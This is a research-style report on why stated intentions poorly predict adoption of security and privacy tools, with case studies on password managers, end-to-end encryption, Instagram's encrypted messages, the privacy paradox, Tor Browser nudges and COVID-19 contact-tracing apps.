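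About a third of Americans tell pollsters they use a password manager. In Aspen Digital's *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2024), 36% of more than 2,000 adults said they used one to create and store strong passwords. Aspen Digital's *2023 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2023) put the figure at 37%. The polling firm Verasight's *Password managers are the top tool Americans use to guard their browsing* (2024) reported 35% when people were asked what they use "when browsing online". If 40% of American non-users also stored passwords in a browser without counting that as using a password manager, as 25 of the 62 people in Germany did, the 36% would rise to about 62%. The German volunteers were not a representative sample, so this only shows how large the undercount could be.

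Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Replication*, asked 437 students and employees of the University of Southern California about each way of storing passwords in turn. The adoption rate in this sample varies widely depending on what counts as use.

| What counts as use | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Any password manager | 94% | All respondents |
| A browser's manager | 77% | All respondents |
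| A manager built into a phone or computer | 69% | All respondents |
| A separate manager | 45% | All respondents |
| Regularly generating passwords with a manager | 26% | Users of any manager |

The format of the question mattered too. In a 2021 survey at George Washington University, people checked every method they used, and 77% reported using a manager. At USC, people moved a slider for each method to show how many of their passwords they handled that way, and any position above zero counted as use. The share who said they forget passwords and reset them was 10% at George Washington and 75% at USC. Charnsethikul and colleagues attribute that difference to the format, which may also explain part of the rise in manager use from 77% to 94%.

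Pearman and colleagues (2019), in *Why people (don't) use password managers effectively*, concluded from interviews that convenience may matter more to users of built-in managers and security to users of separate ones. A survey that describes the danger of stolen passwords before asking about intentions would therefore appeal mainly to the motive of people who use separate managers.

### Students who intended to install one

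Aurigemma, Mattson and Leonard (2017), in *So Much Promise, So Little Use*, showed students at an American private university a video about the risks of poor passwords. The video recommended a password manager, and the researchers suggested LastPass, which was free. Students rated their intention to install a manager within a week. A week later the researchers asked what they had done, including details only a user of the program would know, such as the security score it had calculated for their accounts. Of the 273 students who were not already using a separate manager, 37 (13.5%) had started.

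Aurigemma and colleagues do not report how strongly the 37 adopters had intended to install a manager, but 59 students scored at least 5 out of 7 on intention and did not install one. Even if all 37 adopters had scored that high, only 37 of 96 students with high intentions, or 39%, would have acted. That is below the 50% minimum in Manski's best case and slightly below the 42% in Ackerman's study of 2FA, which takes less time to set up.

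The researchers sorted the reasons non-adopters gave, and some students gave more than one. The last column is the total minus the high-intention group.

| Reason for not installing a manager | High intention (59) | Everyone else (177) |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | 59% | 35% |
| Put it off and forgot | 14% | 15% |
| Needed more information | 12% | 7% |
| Not worried about the threat | 10% | 30% |
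| Already had another method | 8% | 6% |
| Too much effort | 5% | 15% |
| Did not trust managers | 0% | 7% |
| Doubted their own ability | 0% | 6% |

Most students with high intentions already accepted the arguments for using a password manager, so a more persuasive video probably would not have helped them much. Lack of time is also an easy excuse to give a researcher, so some of these students may have cared less than their scores suggested.

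The non-adopters' average intention rose from 4.05 to 4.66 over the week. The researchers did not check whether any of them installed a manager later. They had chosen the one-week interval after interviewing 15 other students, almost all of whom said that if they did not act within a couple of days, they probably never would without another prompt.

### A free manager at two universities

George Washington University was considering buying a separate password manager for everyone on campus, so the 2021 survey asked people how likely they would be to use it. About 68% of respondents said they were likely to, including 71% of those who already used some kind of password manager and 56% of the others.

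USC already gives its students and employees 1Password, and 15% of respondents there said they used it. In *For Users Managing Passwords, Convenience Beats Security*, Charnsethikul tells Ballon that the difference is like joining a gym in January and then not going. But the two surveys questioned different people, so the drop from 68% to 15% doesn't measure how many people failed to act on their intentions. A smaller share of USC respondents, about 47%, said they were likely to use a free manager, and only 35% knew that the university offered one. If everyone who used it knew of the offer, about 43% of those who knew used it.

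Better publicity would have a limited effect. After learning of the offer in the survey, 24% of people who were not using 1Password said they wanted to. If all of them did, use would rise to about 35%, roughly half of what the first survey suggested. Of those who had not taken up the offer, 74% were satisfied with their current method, 67% worried about losing access when they left the university, and 51% expected switching to be troublesome. A built-in manager can therefore reduce demand for a separate one, even if people say they like the idea.

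The 15% is self-reported, and the people who answered a survey about passwords were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The 15% figure would still have been a better starting point than 68% for a forecast at George Washington University.

### Changing a stolen password

A password manager's benefits depend on people replacing their old passwords, especially stolen ones. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested whether warnings prompt people to replace them. The researchers looked up American volunteers' email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a database of stolen logins, and showed each person one real breach that had exposed their password.

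Everyone saw a recommendation to change the password. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw a threat message about how criminals use automated programs to try stolen passwords on hundreds of accounts. A third saw a coping message with the steps, a link and an assurance that the change "only takes a few minutes". A fourth saw both messages. All 1,386 participants then said whether they intended to change the password, and two weeks later 1,175 of them said whether they had.

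| Message added to the recommendation | Intended to change it | Said they had changed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Threat | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Coping | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Threat and coping | 62.3% | 31.1% |
| All participants | 62.6% | 27.2% |

The threat message raised intentions most, but the two messages together raised reported action most. A planner who chose a message by its effect on intentions would have picked a different one from a planner who waited two weeks for reports of action. This evidence is weak, because tests across all four groups found no reliable difference in intentions or in action, and the gap between the threat message and the combination could easily be chance. The paper describes people who saw both messages as 1.54 times more likely to act than people who saw neither, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share who acted was 1.37 times as high.

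Zou and colleagues do not say how many of the people who intended to change their passwords did so. If the people who answered the second survey had the same intentions as the whole sample, and nobody changed a password without having intended to, about 43% of those who intended to change their passwords did. The share would be lower if some people changed a password without having intended to.

The researchers offered a dollar to anyone who uploaded a screenshot of the email confirming the change. Only 77 of the 319 people they asked did so. Most of the others could not find the email or did not want to share it, so the missing screenshots do not prove they lied. Counting only documented changes would cut the rate from 27.2% to 6.6%. In an earlier study of real password data, cited in the paper, 13% of people with accounts on breached sites changed their password within three months of the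 announcement.

Some people had good reason not to change their password. About 17% of participants thought they had no account on the breached site, and 28% were unsure. Others deleted the account, which may protect them better than a new password would. A forecast of password changes would leave out these people, although they may need no further protection.

People who had used the stolen password elsewhere had three times the odds of intending to change it as people who had not, after adjustment for other factors, but their odds of actually changing it were no higher. They seemed to recognise their greater danger when they answered the survey. Half of those who changed the password did so within about a day. Students told Aurigemma and colleagues that they would act within a couple of days or not at all, and they may have been right.

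### Keeping a separate manager

People who install a password manager may stop using it, so forecasting adoption requires predicting continued use as well as installation. Arias Cabarcos and Mayer gave a free three-month 1Password licence to the 37 people who were actually new to password managers. All of them installed it, but 33 were still taking part after one week, 28 after two, 23 after three and 19 after four.

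The researchers did not ask people why they left the study, and some may have tired of the weekly questionnaires but kept the program. Some probably left because the manager was hard to use, since those who left had rated its usability lower in the first week than those who stayed (58.6 against 71.8 out of 100). Participants' most common new complaint was having to unlock the program so often. One said it was easier to type the website's own password.

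At the end of the month, 3 of the remaining 19 said they would keep using 1Password, and 2 of them did so after the trial ended. The third decided it cost too much for such occasional use. Thirteen others were undecided, and none of the 12 who answered the final survey had chosen to adopt a manager. Undecided people will usually lose a subscription manager when the trial expires but keep a built-in one.

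The study of American students measured adoption after one week, before most of this loss would have occurred. If their use had fallen as participation did in Germany between the first and fourth weeks, adoption would have dropped from 13.5% to about 8%. That loss would be far greater than on Facebook, where about 95% of people who enrolled in 2FA after a prompt still had it on after 90 days. People have to keep choosing to use a separate password manager, whereas 2FA stays on unless they turn it off.

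Even the people who kept using the manager made little use of it. Participants had 36 passwords on average and stored 2.6 of them during set-up. By the fourth week, 79% of the remaining users had warnings about weak or reused passwords, which they saw every time they sent the researchers a screenshot. None of them changed a password in response.

### Forecasting use without an intention

For a separate manager, a forecaster can multiply the share of people who intend to install one by a conversion rate, and then by the share who will keep it. This does not work for a built-in manager, because many of its users never formed an intention. The most useful figure would be the share of people who accept when a browser offers to save a password, which browser makers can count. People's opinions of a default are a poor substitute for that figure. Only 28% of the people at USC who did not use the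 free manager liked the idea of having it set up automatically with their university account, but automatic set-up could still lead far more than 28% to use it.

A built-in manager may spread widely without changing the passwords it stores. Although 94% of respondents at USC used some kind of manager, the typical manager user had let one generate passwords for only 10% of their accounts. Few did so for accounts they considered important or used often, because they wanted to remember those passwords. The typical respondent had a unique password on 40% of accounts, with medians of 20% for students and 70% for faculty. For a planner who wants to stop thieves from using one stolen password on many sites, it is more useful to forecast the share of accounts with unique passwords than the share of people with a manager.

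## Encrypted messaging, email and backups

As with password managers, people have to seek out some encryption tools, while others are on by default. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver can read a message, not the company that carries it or a thief who breaks into its servers. The protection is much the same whether users must turn it on or the service turns it on for everyone, so comparing services shows how much adoption depends on the default.

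### Email

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, the best-known tool for encrypting email, in 1991. Each person creates two linked keys, a public one to hand out and a private one to keep secret. The sender encrypts a message with the receiver's public key, and only the receiver's private key can open it. The receiver must therefore have created keys, and the sender must have the right public key, before the sender can encrypt a message. S/MIME works in a similar way but uses certificates that tie a key to an email address.

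*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) measured the use of email encryption at a large university over 27 years, covering 81.6 million messages from 37,089 users. Only 5.46% of the users ever used PGP or S/MIME, and about 49,000 emails (0.06%) were encrypted.

Signed emails were far more common, at 2.8%. A sender can add a signature, which proves who sent the message, without the receiver having set anything up, but encryption requires both people to have keys. If the emails had passed between random pairs of users, the sender and receiver would both have been among the 5.46% only about 0.3% of the time (0.0546 × 0.0546).

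Even S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates encrypted only 3.36% of the emails they sent one another, on average, so the lack of a partner with keys is not the only obstacle. People who read their email in several programs encrypted less, presumably because they had to set up their keys in each one.

Survey answers suggest much more demand. In *Secure Email*, Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues (2021) found that more than 60% of email users did not know that such tools existed, yet 78% wanted to make sure nobody else could write email in their name. A signature helps receivers spot such forgeries. A forecast based on the 78% would have predicted 28 times as much signing as the university recorded. The two groups were different people, but the larger problem is that almost anyone would like to be safe from impersonation, and saying so does not require managing keys.

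### Messages, backups and web pages

*SoK* (2018), a review of attempts to secure email, contrasts PGP's low adoption with WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, which each had over a billion users. The Messenger figure counts everyone who could have used end-to-end encryption, but at the time they had to start a separate "secret conversation" to get it. Meta began to make it the default on Messenger only in 2023.

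| Protection | How people get it | Published figure for use |
|---|---|---|
| Email encryption | Opt-in | 0.06% of emails at one university |
| Telegram's secret chats | Opt-in for each chat | None |
| Instagram's encrypted messages, 2023 to 2026 | Opt-in for each chat, in some regions | "Very few people", with no number |
| Apple's Advanced Data Protection | Opt-in | None |
| Messenger, from 2023 | Default for personal chats | None, and group chats still lack it |
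| WhatsApp, from 2016 | Always on | Everyone who sends personal messages |
| Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) | Site owners and browser makers decide | 95% to 99% of pages loaded in Chrome by about 2020 |

WhatsApp's encryption is mandatory, so everyone who uses the app has adopted it. Most of them chose WhatsApp because their friends were on it.

People can have end-to-end encryption for their messages but not for the backups of those messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end as they travel between phones, but it protects backups on Apple's or Google's servers this way only if the user turns on an option added in 2021. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos and notes, is also opt-in. To turn it on, users must update all their devices and, because Apple can no longer restore their data, set up a recovery contact or recovery key.

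In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK, after the government demanded access to encrypted data. Nobody could have predicted this from a survey of British iPhone owners a month earlier. The change affected all of them at once, and Manski's bounds exclude events of that kind.

HTTPS, which stops outsiders from reading traffic between a browser and a website, spread fastest of all. According to Google, 30% to 45% of pages loaded in Chrome used it in 2015, and 95% to 99% did by about 2020. Visitors had to do almost nothing for this to happen. The non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving site owners free certificates in late 2015, and Chrome started labeling sites without HTTPS "Not secure" in 2018. A forecaster in 2015 would have learned more from the plans of a few browser makers and hosting companies than from a survey of web users.

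### Why Instagram dropped encrypted messages

Instagram introduced optional encrypted messages in 2023, announced in March 2026 that it would withdraw them, and removed them on 8 May, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. Instagram can now read the content of direct messages. In Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*, a Meta spokesperson cited low uptake, saying that "very few people were opting in" and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp.

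Critics replied that Meta had caused the low uptake itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that turning on encryption took four steps and few people knew about the option. In *Built to fail*, Sifaoui (2026) added that Instagram offered encryption only in selected regions, and argued that such conditions hold down use regardless of what people prefer.

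Uptake could be a poor measure of demand, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 users live where the option exists, and 40 of those know about it. If all 40 want encryption and half of them finish the four steps, 20 people (2%) will use it. If only 20 want it and half of them finish, 10 people (1%) will. Demand is twice as high in the first case, but Meta could fairly have said that "very few" people used it in both.

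Meta's argument still has some merit. People who cared strongly about encryption could have searched for the setting, and many of them may already have been using WhatsApp for private conversations. Low uptake shows that few Instagram users wanted encryption there enough to look for it, but not how many would have kept it if Instagram had switched it on for them. Neither Meta nor its critics gave that number. Meta could have found out by turning encryption on for a random group and counting how many switched it off, much as Facebook tested its 2FA prompts on random groups.

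Meta had also failed to carry out an intention of its own. In a 2022 white paper, it said it was building default end-to-end encryption for both Messenger and Instagram. Personal chats on Messenger got it, but EFF notes that group chats there still lack it by default, and Instagram withdrew end-to-end encryption. The withdrawal was still attracting criticism in late November, when GadgetBond's *Meta's new Direct app raises fresh privacy questions* (2026) linked it to concerns about another Meta product.

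### The privacy paradox

People often say they care about privacy and then give their data away for very little. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and they disagree about whether the cause is that people's preferences are weak or that protective choices are burdensome.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers built their tests into the sign-up for a 2014 MIT project that gave undergraduates bitcoin and a choice of digital wallets. When offered a pizza to share, far fewer students protected their friends' contact details. The random order of the wallets also affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. More information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring choices closer to those preferences. Athey told Stanford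 News (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" to preserve their privacy.

The pizza result suggests that students place little value on privacy, at least their friends'. The wallet-order result may have a different explanation, because a student who picks the first wallet on a list may not have considered privacy at all. In either case, a forecaster could not rely on the students' stated preferences.

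*Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, pooled 166 studies with 75,269 participants. People who worried more about privacy were less likely to use online services and share information, and more likely to take protective measures, but their worries did not predict whether they used social networks.

A later meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues concluded that the privacy paradox exists, because privacy concerns had no significant direct effect on what people disclosed. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, reran the analysis and found errors in the figures behind this conclusion. They also objected that a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect, and that Yu and colleagues had ignored how concerns can affect behaviour by changing intentions. The simple correlation between concern and disclosure was −0.063,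 small but statistically significant.

Dienlin and Sun proposed treating any correlation weaker than 0.05 as too small to matter. The plausible range from Baruh and colleagues' data, −0.18 to −0.07, is entirely stronger than that, so they reject the claim that concern and disclosure are unrelated. But concern accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how much people share at the strong end of the range, and 0.5% at the weak end. Worried people do behave a little more cautiously, but a forecaster who knows how worried someone is still knows very little about what that person will do.

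Others accept that the gap is real but deny that it reveals weak preferences. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people cannot tell what a company will do with their data or what harm may follow, so they have no clear risk to act on. To test this, Cofone offered 357 Americans a choice between a $7 Starbucks voucher that required their name and favourite drink to appear on a promotional website and a $5 voucher that kept both private. People could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website.

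When waiting was free, 22% of people waited. The share fell to 14% when waiting cut a dollar from the voucher, and rose to 61% when choosing at once cost a dollar. Cofone concludes that people mainly wanted to keep their options open until they knew more, and did not fear giving in to temptation later.

The 61% are weak evidence for this, because waiting earned them an extra dollar and they may have wanted the money. The people who gave up a dollar are more informative. Seventeen of 118 (14%) paid to wait and 12 of 120 (10%) paid to lock in the private voucher early, a difference that could easily be chance. The control group provides clearer evidence that some people value privacy, since a quarter immediately took the $5 voucher, giving up $2 to keep a harmless fact about themselves off a website.

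Cofone also cites an experiment in which people demanded more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the ratio is usually about three. This gap matters because people have to spend time and effort to gain an opt-in protection, while they already have a default one and would have to give it up. If someone would spend a dollar's worth of effort to gain encryption, would want five dollars to part with it, and finds changing any setting as annoying as losing two dollars, that person will leave encryption off on Instagram but would leave it on if it were the default. The same preferences can therefore produce both low opt-in rates and low opt-out rates.

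Experiments with cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, support the view that small inconveniences matter. *Designing Consent* randomly varied the banners. When the design did not push people either way, they accepted all cookies more than half of the time, so many people do not mind tracking much. But placing an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices towards the options that were easier to reach, and many people dismissed the banner without choosing.

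Adoption depends on both how much people want a protection and how much effort it takes, and a forecaster needs to know how much each matters to predict the effect of a better design. Removing three of four set-up steps could raise use several times over if many people want the protection but give up halfway, but it will hardly raise use if few people want it. A survey of how much people care about privacy cannot distinguish these cases, but a trial that randomly assigns people to a shorter or longer set-up can.

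### Prompts to use Tor Browser

Tor Browser hides people's browsing from advertisers, internet providers and governments by sending it through a network of relays and making its users hard to tell apart. It is free but often slow, and some websites block it. In *Increasing Adoption of Tor Browser Using Informational and Planning Nudges*, Story, Smullen and colleagues (2022) tested whether nudges like those they had earlier tried with mobile payments would get more people to use Tor Browser.

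They looked for people likely to want it. Of 1,870 Americans who answered a screening survey, 689 qualified. These people had recently used private browsing or a VPN (a service that hides traffic from the internet provider), had not used Tor Browser in the past week, were comfortable installing software and were "very interested" in preventing at least one privacy threat. The 537 who completed the experiment fell into four groups:

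- The control group read only that Tor Browser is an alternative web browser.
- A second group read about the threats, what Tor Browser does about them and how to install it.
- A third group read the same information and planned which activities they would use it for.
- A fourth group did all of this and, a week later, anyone who had run into difficulties could also plan how to overcome them.

| Group | Used it in the first week | Used it in the fifth week |
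|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.9% | 15.4% |
| Information | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Information and activity plan | 29.8% | 32.2% |
| Information, activity plan and plan for difficulties | 29.8% | 29.2% |

The third and fourth groups have the same first-week figure because Story and colleagues had not yet treated them differently. All the figures are self-reported, and the fifth-week figures cover only the 491 people who answered the last survey.

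Information increased use of Tor Browser for five weeks. Adding activity plans had no statistically detectable further effect, as in the mobile payments experiment. Among people who had met similar difficulties, 65.9% of those who had planned how to handle them used the browser the following week, compared with 42.3% of those who had not. Three weeks later the difference had disappeared. Story and colleagues suspect that it arose partly because people were trying out their plans.

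Intentions predicted use better than anything else in the study. People who said they intended to use Tor Browser in the coming week had about 21 times the odds of using it as people who did not, after adjustment for age, income, earlier experience and other factors. But intentions were a poor guide to how long the information's effect on use would last. Two weeks after the information was given, the groups no longer differed reliably in their intentions, but three weeks later the informed group was still using the browser more.

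Participants were chosen for their strong interest in preventing the threats Tor Browser addresses, yet their most common explanation for not using it was that they had no need for it. Others said they had been busy or had forgotten. Even a written plan did not guarantee that people used it at the right moment. Participants listed 598 activities they might do in Tor Browser and later reported having done 407 of them, but they used Tor Browser for only 180 of those 407 (44%).

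The control group's 15% suggests that the other figures are inflated. These people had read only a single uninformative sentence, and none had used the browser in the week before the screening survey. Repeated questions about it probably led some of them to try it. The recruits were also unusually willing, so the rates would be far too high as a forecast for the public. The gain from information, roughly ten percentage points, may also be smaller among people who are less interested.

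### When contacts have to move too

Someone can start using Tor Browser on their own, but a messaging app is useless until the people they write to have installed it. Each additional user makes the app more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect.

In January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access. The changes mainly concerned messages to businesses and did not affect the encryption of personal chats, but many people thought WhatsApp planned to share their private conversations with Facebook. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, people downloaded Signal, a non-profit app that encrypts everything end to end, about 7.5 million times from 6 to 10 January, 43 times the previous week's total. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May.

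The wave of downloads was huge for Signal, but even if each one had come from a different WhatsApp user, they would have made up less than 0.4% of WhatsApp's roughly two billion users. Installing Signal did not require deleting WhatsApp either, and by 2025 WhatsApp had more than three billion monthly users. Others went to Telegram, which reported 25 million new users in three days. People who moved there for privacy gave up WhatsApp's always-on end-to-end encryption, because Telegram offers it only in secret chats that users have to start themselves.

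If 20% of their contacts install Signal, people who leave WhatsApp can reach only those contacts on it. A group chat is harder to move because every member has to install Signal. In a group of five, if each of the other four members has an independent 20% chance of installing it, all four will do so 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). Even at 50% each, the chance is only about 6%. Friends tend to move together, so real groups would move more often than this, but most people would still have to keep WhatsApp for the contacts who stayed.

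During that week, millions of people could have sincerely told a survey that they intended to switch, then found nobody to write to on the new app. Their answers depended on what others would do. The rate at which intentions turn into adoption for a tool that people use alone, such as a password manager, would not account for that. A better survey would ask how many of a respondent's regular contacts already use the app, and whether the respondent would switch if only a few of them did.

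Companies can also remove the problem by encrypting messages between the apps people already have. EFF reports that Google and Apple are working together on end-to-end encryption for RCS, the standard that is replacing ordinary text messages. If they turn it on for everyone, Android and iPhone owners will be able to message each other privately without having to persuade each other to install anything.

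## Contact-tracing apps in the COVID-19 pandemic

A contact-tracing app can register a meeting only if both people use it. When two users come close, their phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and store them. If one user later tests positive for the coronavirus and enters the result, the app warns users whose phones were nearby for long enough, typically within two metres for 15 minutes. If people meet at random, the share of meetings the app can register is roughly the square of the share of people who use it, so 20% uptake covers 4% of meetings and 60% uptake covers 36%.

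Governments wanted to know in advance how many people would install a contact-tracing app. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom and colleagues, 2020) cites a simulation in which an app reduced infections in the UK at any level of uptake but could stop the epidemic only if about 60% of the population used it. Some later writers treated roughly 60% as the minimum for an app to be useful, which was too strict. The app for England and Wales had less than half that uptake, but *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that it prevented about a million infections in its first year, with a plausible range of 450,000 to 1.4 million.

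### What people said before launch

Altmann and colleagues surveyed 5,995 people online in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US between 20 March and 10 April 2020, before any of these countries had a contact-tracing app. Respondents read a description of an app and rated how likely they were to install it, from "definitely install" to "definitely won't install". British respondents read that the National Health Service would develop the app, that installing it took one click on a link, and that it would ask users who had been in contact with an infected person to stay at home for 14 days or until they had been tested. Overall, 74.8% of respondents said they would probably or definitely install the app, and the share was at least 68% in every country.

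Altmann and colleagues also asked about an app that phone companies would install automatically and users could remove. Of the respondents, 67.7% said they would probably or definitely keep it, seven percentage points fewer than said they would install the app themselves. The researchers still expect automatic installation to raise uptake, because it also reaches people who procrastinate or have never heard of the app. The second question probably measured disapproval of automatic installation, since people who distrusted their government were more likely to prefer a voluntary app.

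The survey also screened out some reluctant people. Of the 10,308 who agreed to take part, only 6,166 passed a comprehension test on the description and went on to the main questions. In a repeat of the German survey, people who failed the test were less willing to install the app. If half of those who dropped out at this stage would have installed it, the 74.8% would fall to about 65%.

Other surveys found less enthusiasm. The table gives each result with its best-case bounds. The lower bound is half the share who said yes, and the upper bound is 50 percentage points above the lower one.

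| Survey | What counts as yes | Yes | Best-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, spring 2020 | Would probably or definitely install | 74.8% | 37% to 87% |
| Wales | Planned to use | 55.7% | 28% to 78% |
| US | Would or probably would use | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| France | Supported an app or was willing | 49.7% | 25% to 75% |
| Flanders, Belgium | Intended to use | 48.7% | 24% to 74% |
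| Germany, launch week | Could install and probably or definitely would | 37.9% | 19% to 69% |

The Welsh figure comes from *To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, in which a third of respondents skipped the question and their answers had to be inferred. The Flemish figure comes from *Adoption of a Contact Tracing App for Containing COVID-19* (Walrave, Waeterloos and Ponnet, 2020). The American figure comes from a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll, cited in the review *Contact tracing apps for the COVID-19 pandemic*. In the French survey, *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing*, only 19.2% of 1,003 people clearly supported an app and half were reluctant, whereas at least 68% of the French respondents in the five-country survey had said they would install one.

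*Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Blom, Wenz and colleagues, 2021) reports a German survey from the week of the launch, when people could read about the real app. Blom and colleagues attribute the higher five-country figure to its sample of online volunteers, who tend to like technology. But Altmann and colleagues had repeated their German survey with a panel that another company recruited offline at random, and the results barely changed. Part of the difference arises because Blom and colleagues counted people as willing only if they had a suitable phone and could operate the app. Among the 81% who met those conditions, about 47% were willing, still at least 20 points below the earlier figure. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to the two months between the surveys, when infections in Germany fell and the app became a real product.

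### Downloads, active users and smartphone owners

Official counts of downloads soon followed. The early German figures come from The Markup (2020) and Blom and colleagues, and the StopCovid figure comes from the review that reported the American poll. The others come from *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022), which compared official data on nine apps. Percentages are shares of the whole population, including children.

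| App | Date | Downloads | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, StopCovid | First three weeks, 2020 | 1.9 million (3%) | No figure |
| France, TousAntiCovid | July 2021 | 25 million (38%) | No figure |
| Germany, Corona-Warn-App | August 2020 | 16 million (19%) | No figure |
| Germany, Corona-Warn-App | November 2020 | 22.4 million (27%) | No figure |
| Germany, Corona-Warn-App | July 2021 | 31 million (37%) | No figure |
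| Italy, Immuni | July 2021 | 12.2 million (20%) | No figure |
| England and Wales, NHS COVID-19 | December 2020 | 21 million (35%) | 16.5 million (28%) |
| Washington State, WA Notify | April 2021 | 2 million (26%) | No figure |

How close the British app came to the 60% target depends on the population used as the denominator. Sun and colleagues report downloads equal to 31% of the UK population, but the app served only England and Wales, where the share was about 35%. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* reports that the same 21 million downloads came to 56% of smartphone owners aged 16 and over.

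Downloads also overstate use, because one person can install an app on several phones or delete it. Of StopCovid's 1.9 million early downloads, 460,000 were later removed. In the British survey, 81 (14%) of the 571 people who had downloaded the NHS app had deleted it, mostly because they thought it didn't work or did not want to be tracked. Active users amounted to 79% of downloads in the UK, 69% in Switzerland, 47% in Canada and 21% in New Zealand, which had the highest download rate (60% of the population). This ratio varies too much between countries for a forecaster to apply one country's figure to another.

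American figures are even harder to compare. Officials in 11 states gave adoption rates of 19% to 49%, but some states divided by their whole population and others by an estimate of smartphone owners, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19 exposure notification apps are available. Are they working*. In Virginia, fewer than one resident in ten had downloaded the app by December 2020, according to PBS's *Despite promise, few in US adopting COVID-19 exposure apps*, while the state put the share at almost 20% of smartphone owners aged 18 to 65.

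### Following the same people

Blom and colleagues interviewed the same Germans every week, so they could check whether the people who installed a contact-tracing app were the ones who had said they would, which download counts cannot show. On 10 July 2020, almost a month after the app's launch, 36% of people aged 18 to 77 said they had it, close to the 37.9% who had been able and willing to install it. Among the 2,877 people who answered both times, willingness and installation correlated at 0.6, well above the average of 0.42 in research on intentions.

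Blom and colleagues do not publish the table behind this correlation, but it can be approximated. If both answers were yes or no and the shares matched the full sample, an r of 0.6 means that about 28 people in 100 were willing to install the app and did, 10 were willing but did not, and 8 installed it without having been willing. Nearly three quarters of the willing group would then have installed it, compared with about one in seven of the others. The total was accurate because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, as they did among American voters in 2008.

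That agreement looks less impressive beside the official count. People aged 18 to 77 make up about three quarters of Germany's 83 million inhabitants, so 36% of them is about 22 million people. A month after the survey, the app had only about 16 million downloads. Even if every download came from a different person in that age range, only about 26% of the age group could have had it. Either some panel members wrongly said they had installed the app, or people who answer weekly questions about the pandemic are keener on it than the public, as Blom and colleagues expected. The survey therefore predicted its panel's later answers more accurately than actual adoption in Germany.

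Uptake was also no higher among the people whose use of the app would have done the most good. Of those who saw others several times a week and worked full time outside the home, 92% had a suitable phone but only 31% were willing to install the app and follow its instructions. Only 13% of the unwilling people in this group were very worried about their privacy, although Altmann and colleagues had found that privacy and security were the main objections. A larger share, 65%, thought the economic damage of the government's measures outweighed the benefits. Older people with health problems were more willing, but over a third lacked a suitable phone.

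Séverine Toussaert, who worked on the five-country survey, later acknowledged that low installation rates had undermined the apps. In *Upping uptake of COVID contact tracing apps*, Toussaert highlighted a study by Munzert and colleagues (2021) that did not rely on self-reports. They combined a German survey panel with tracking data from members' phones to see who used the Corona-Warn-App, then tried to persuade those who did not. Videos with information or appeals hardly raised uptake, but small payments raised it strongly. Information had worked better for Apple Pay, but Germans had already heard a great deal about their app, so they probably learned little from one more message.

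### Why countries differed

The spring survey did not even rank the countries correctly. Italian respondents were 15 percentage points more willing than Americans and clearly more willing than Germans, yet a year after launch Germany had almost twice Italy's share of downloads. French respondents were among the most willing, but France's first app reached 3%.

Altmann and colleagues suggest one reason. They interviewed Italians near the peak of the first wave and expected people to feel less need for an app as infections fell. Germany launched its app in mid-June, when infections were low, and England and Wales launched theirs on 24 September. But delay cannot explain the ranking, because England and Wales launched last of the four European countries and still overtook Italy within three months, perhaps helped by a second wave of infections.

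Politics mattered too. Trust in government was one of the best predictors of willingness, with a gap of 26 points between people who trusted it completely and those who did not trust it at all. In Italy, some politicians and regional governments publicly criticised the app after its launch, and Sicily and Sardinia built their own, according to *“Immuni” and the National Health System*. Surveys in March could not have captured these reactions. Even Italy's 20% probably overstates demand for contact tracing, because people could also use Immuni to obtain the "Green Pass", a mandatory COVID certificate, and downloads rose when they needed one. The same motive may have raised the French total for July 2021.

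Many people in the US who said they would install a contact-tracing app never had one available. There was no national app, and GAO reports that only 26 of 56 states and territories (including Washington, DC) had launched their own by June 2021, the first in August 2020. In places that did launch, how people got the protection made a large difference to adoption. In some states, Apple showed iPhone owners a pop-up inviting them to turn on exposure warnings in their phone's settings, and PBS found notably higher adoption there. In Washington State, 13% of residents had turned on the warnings within four days, more than Virginia's app had reached in four months.

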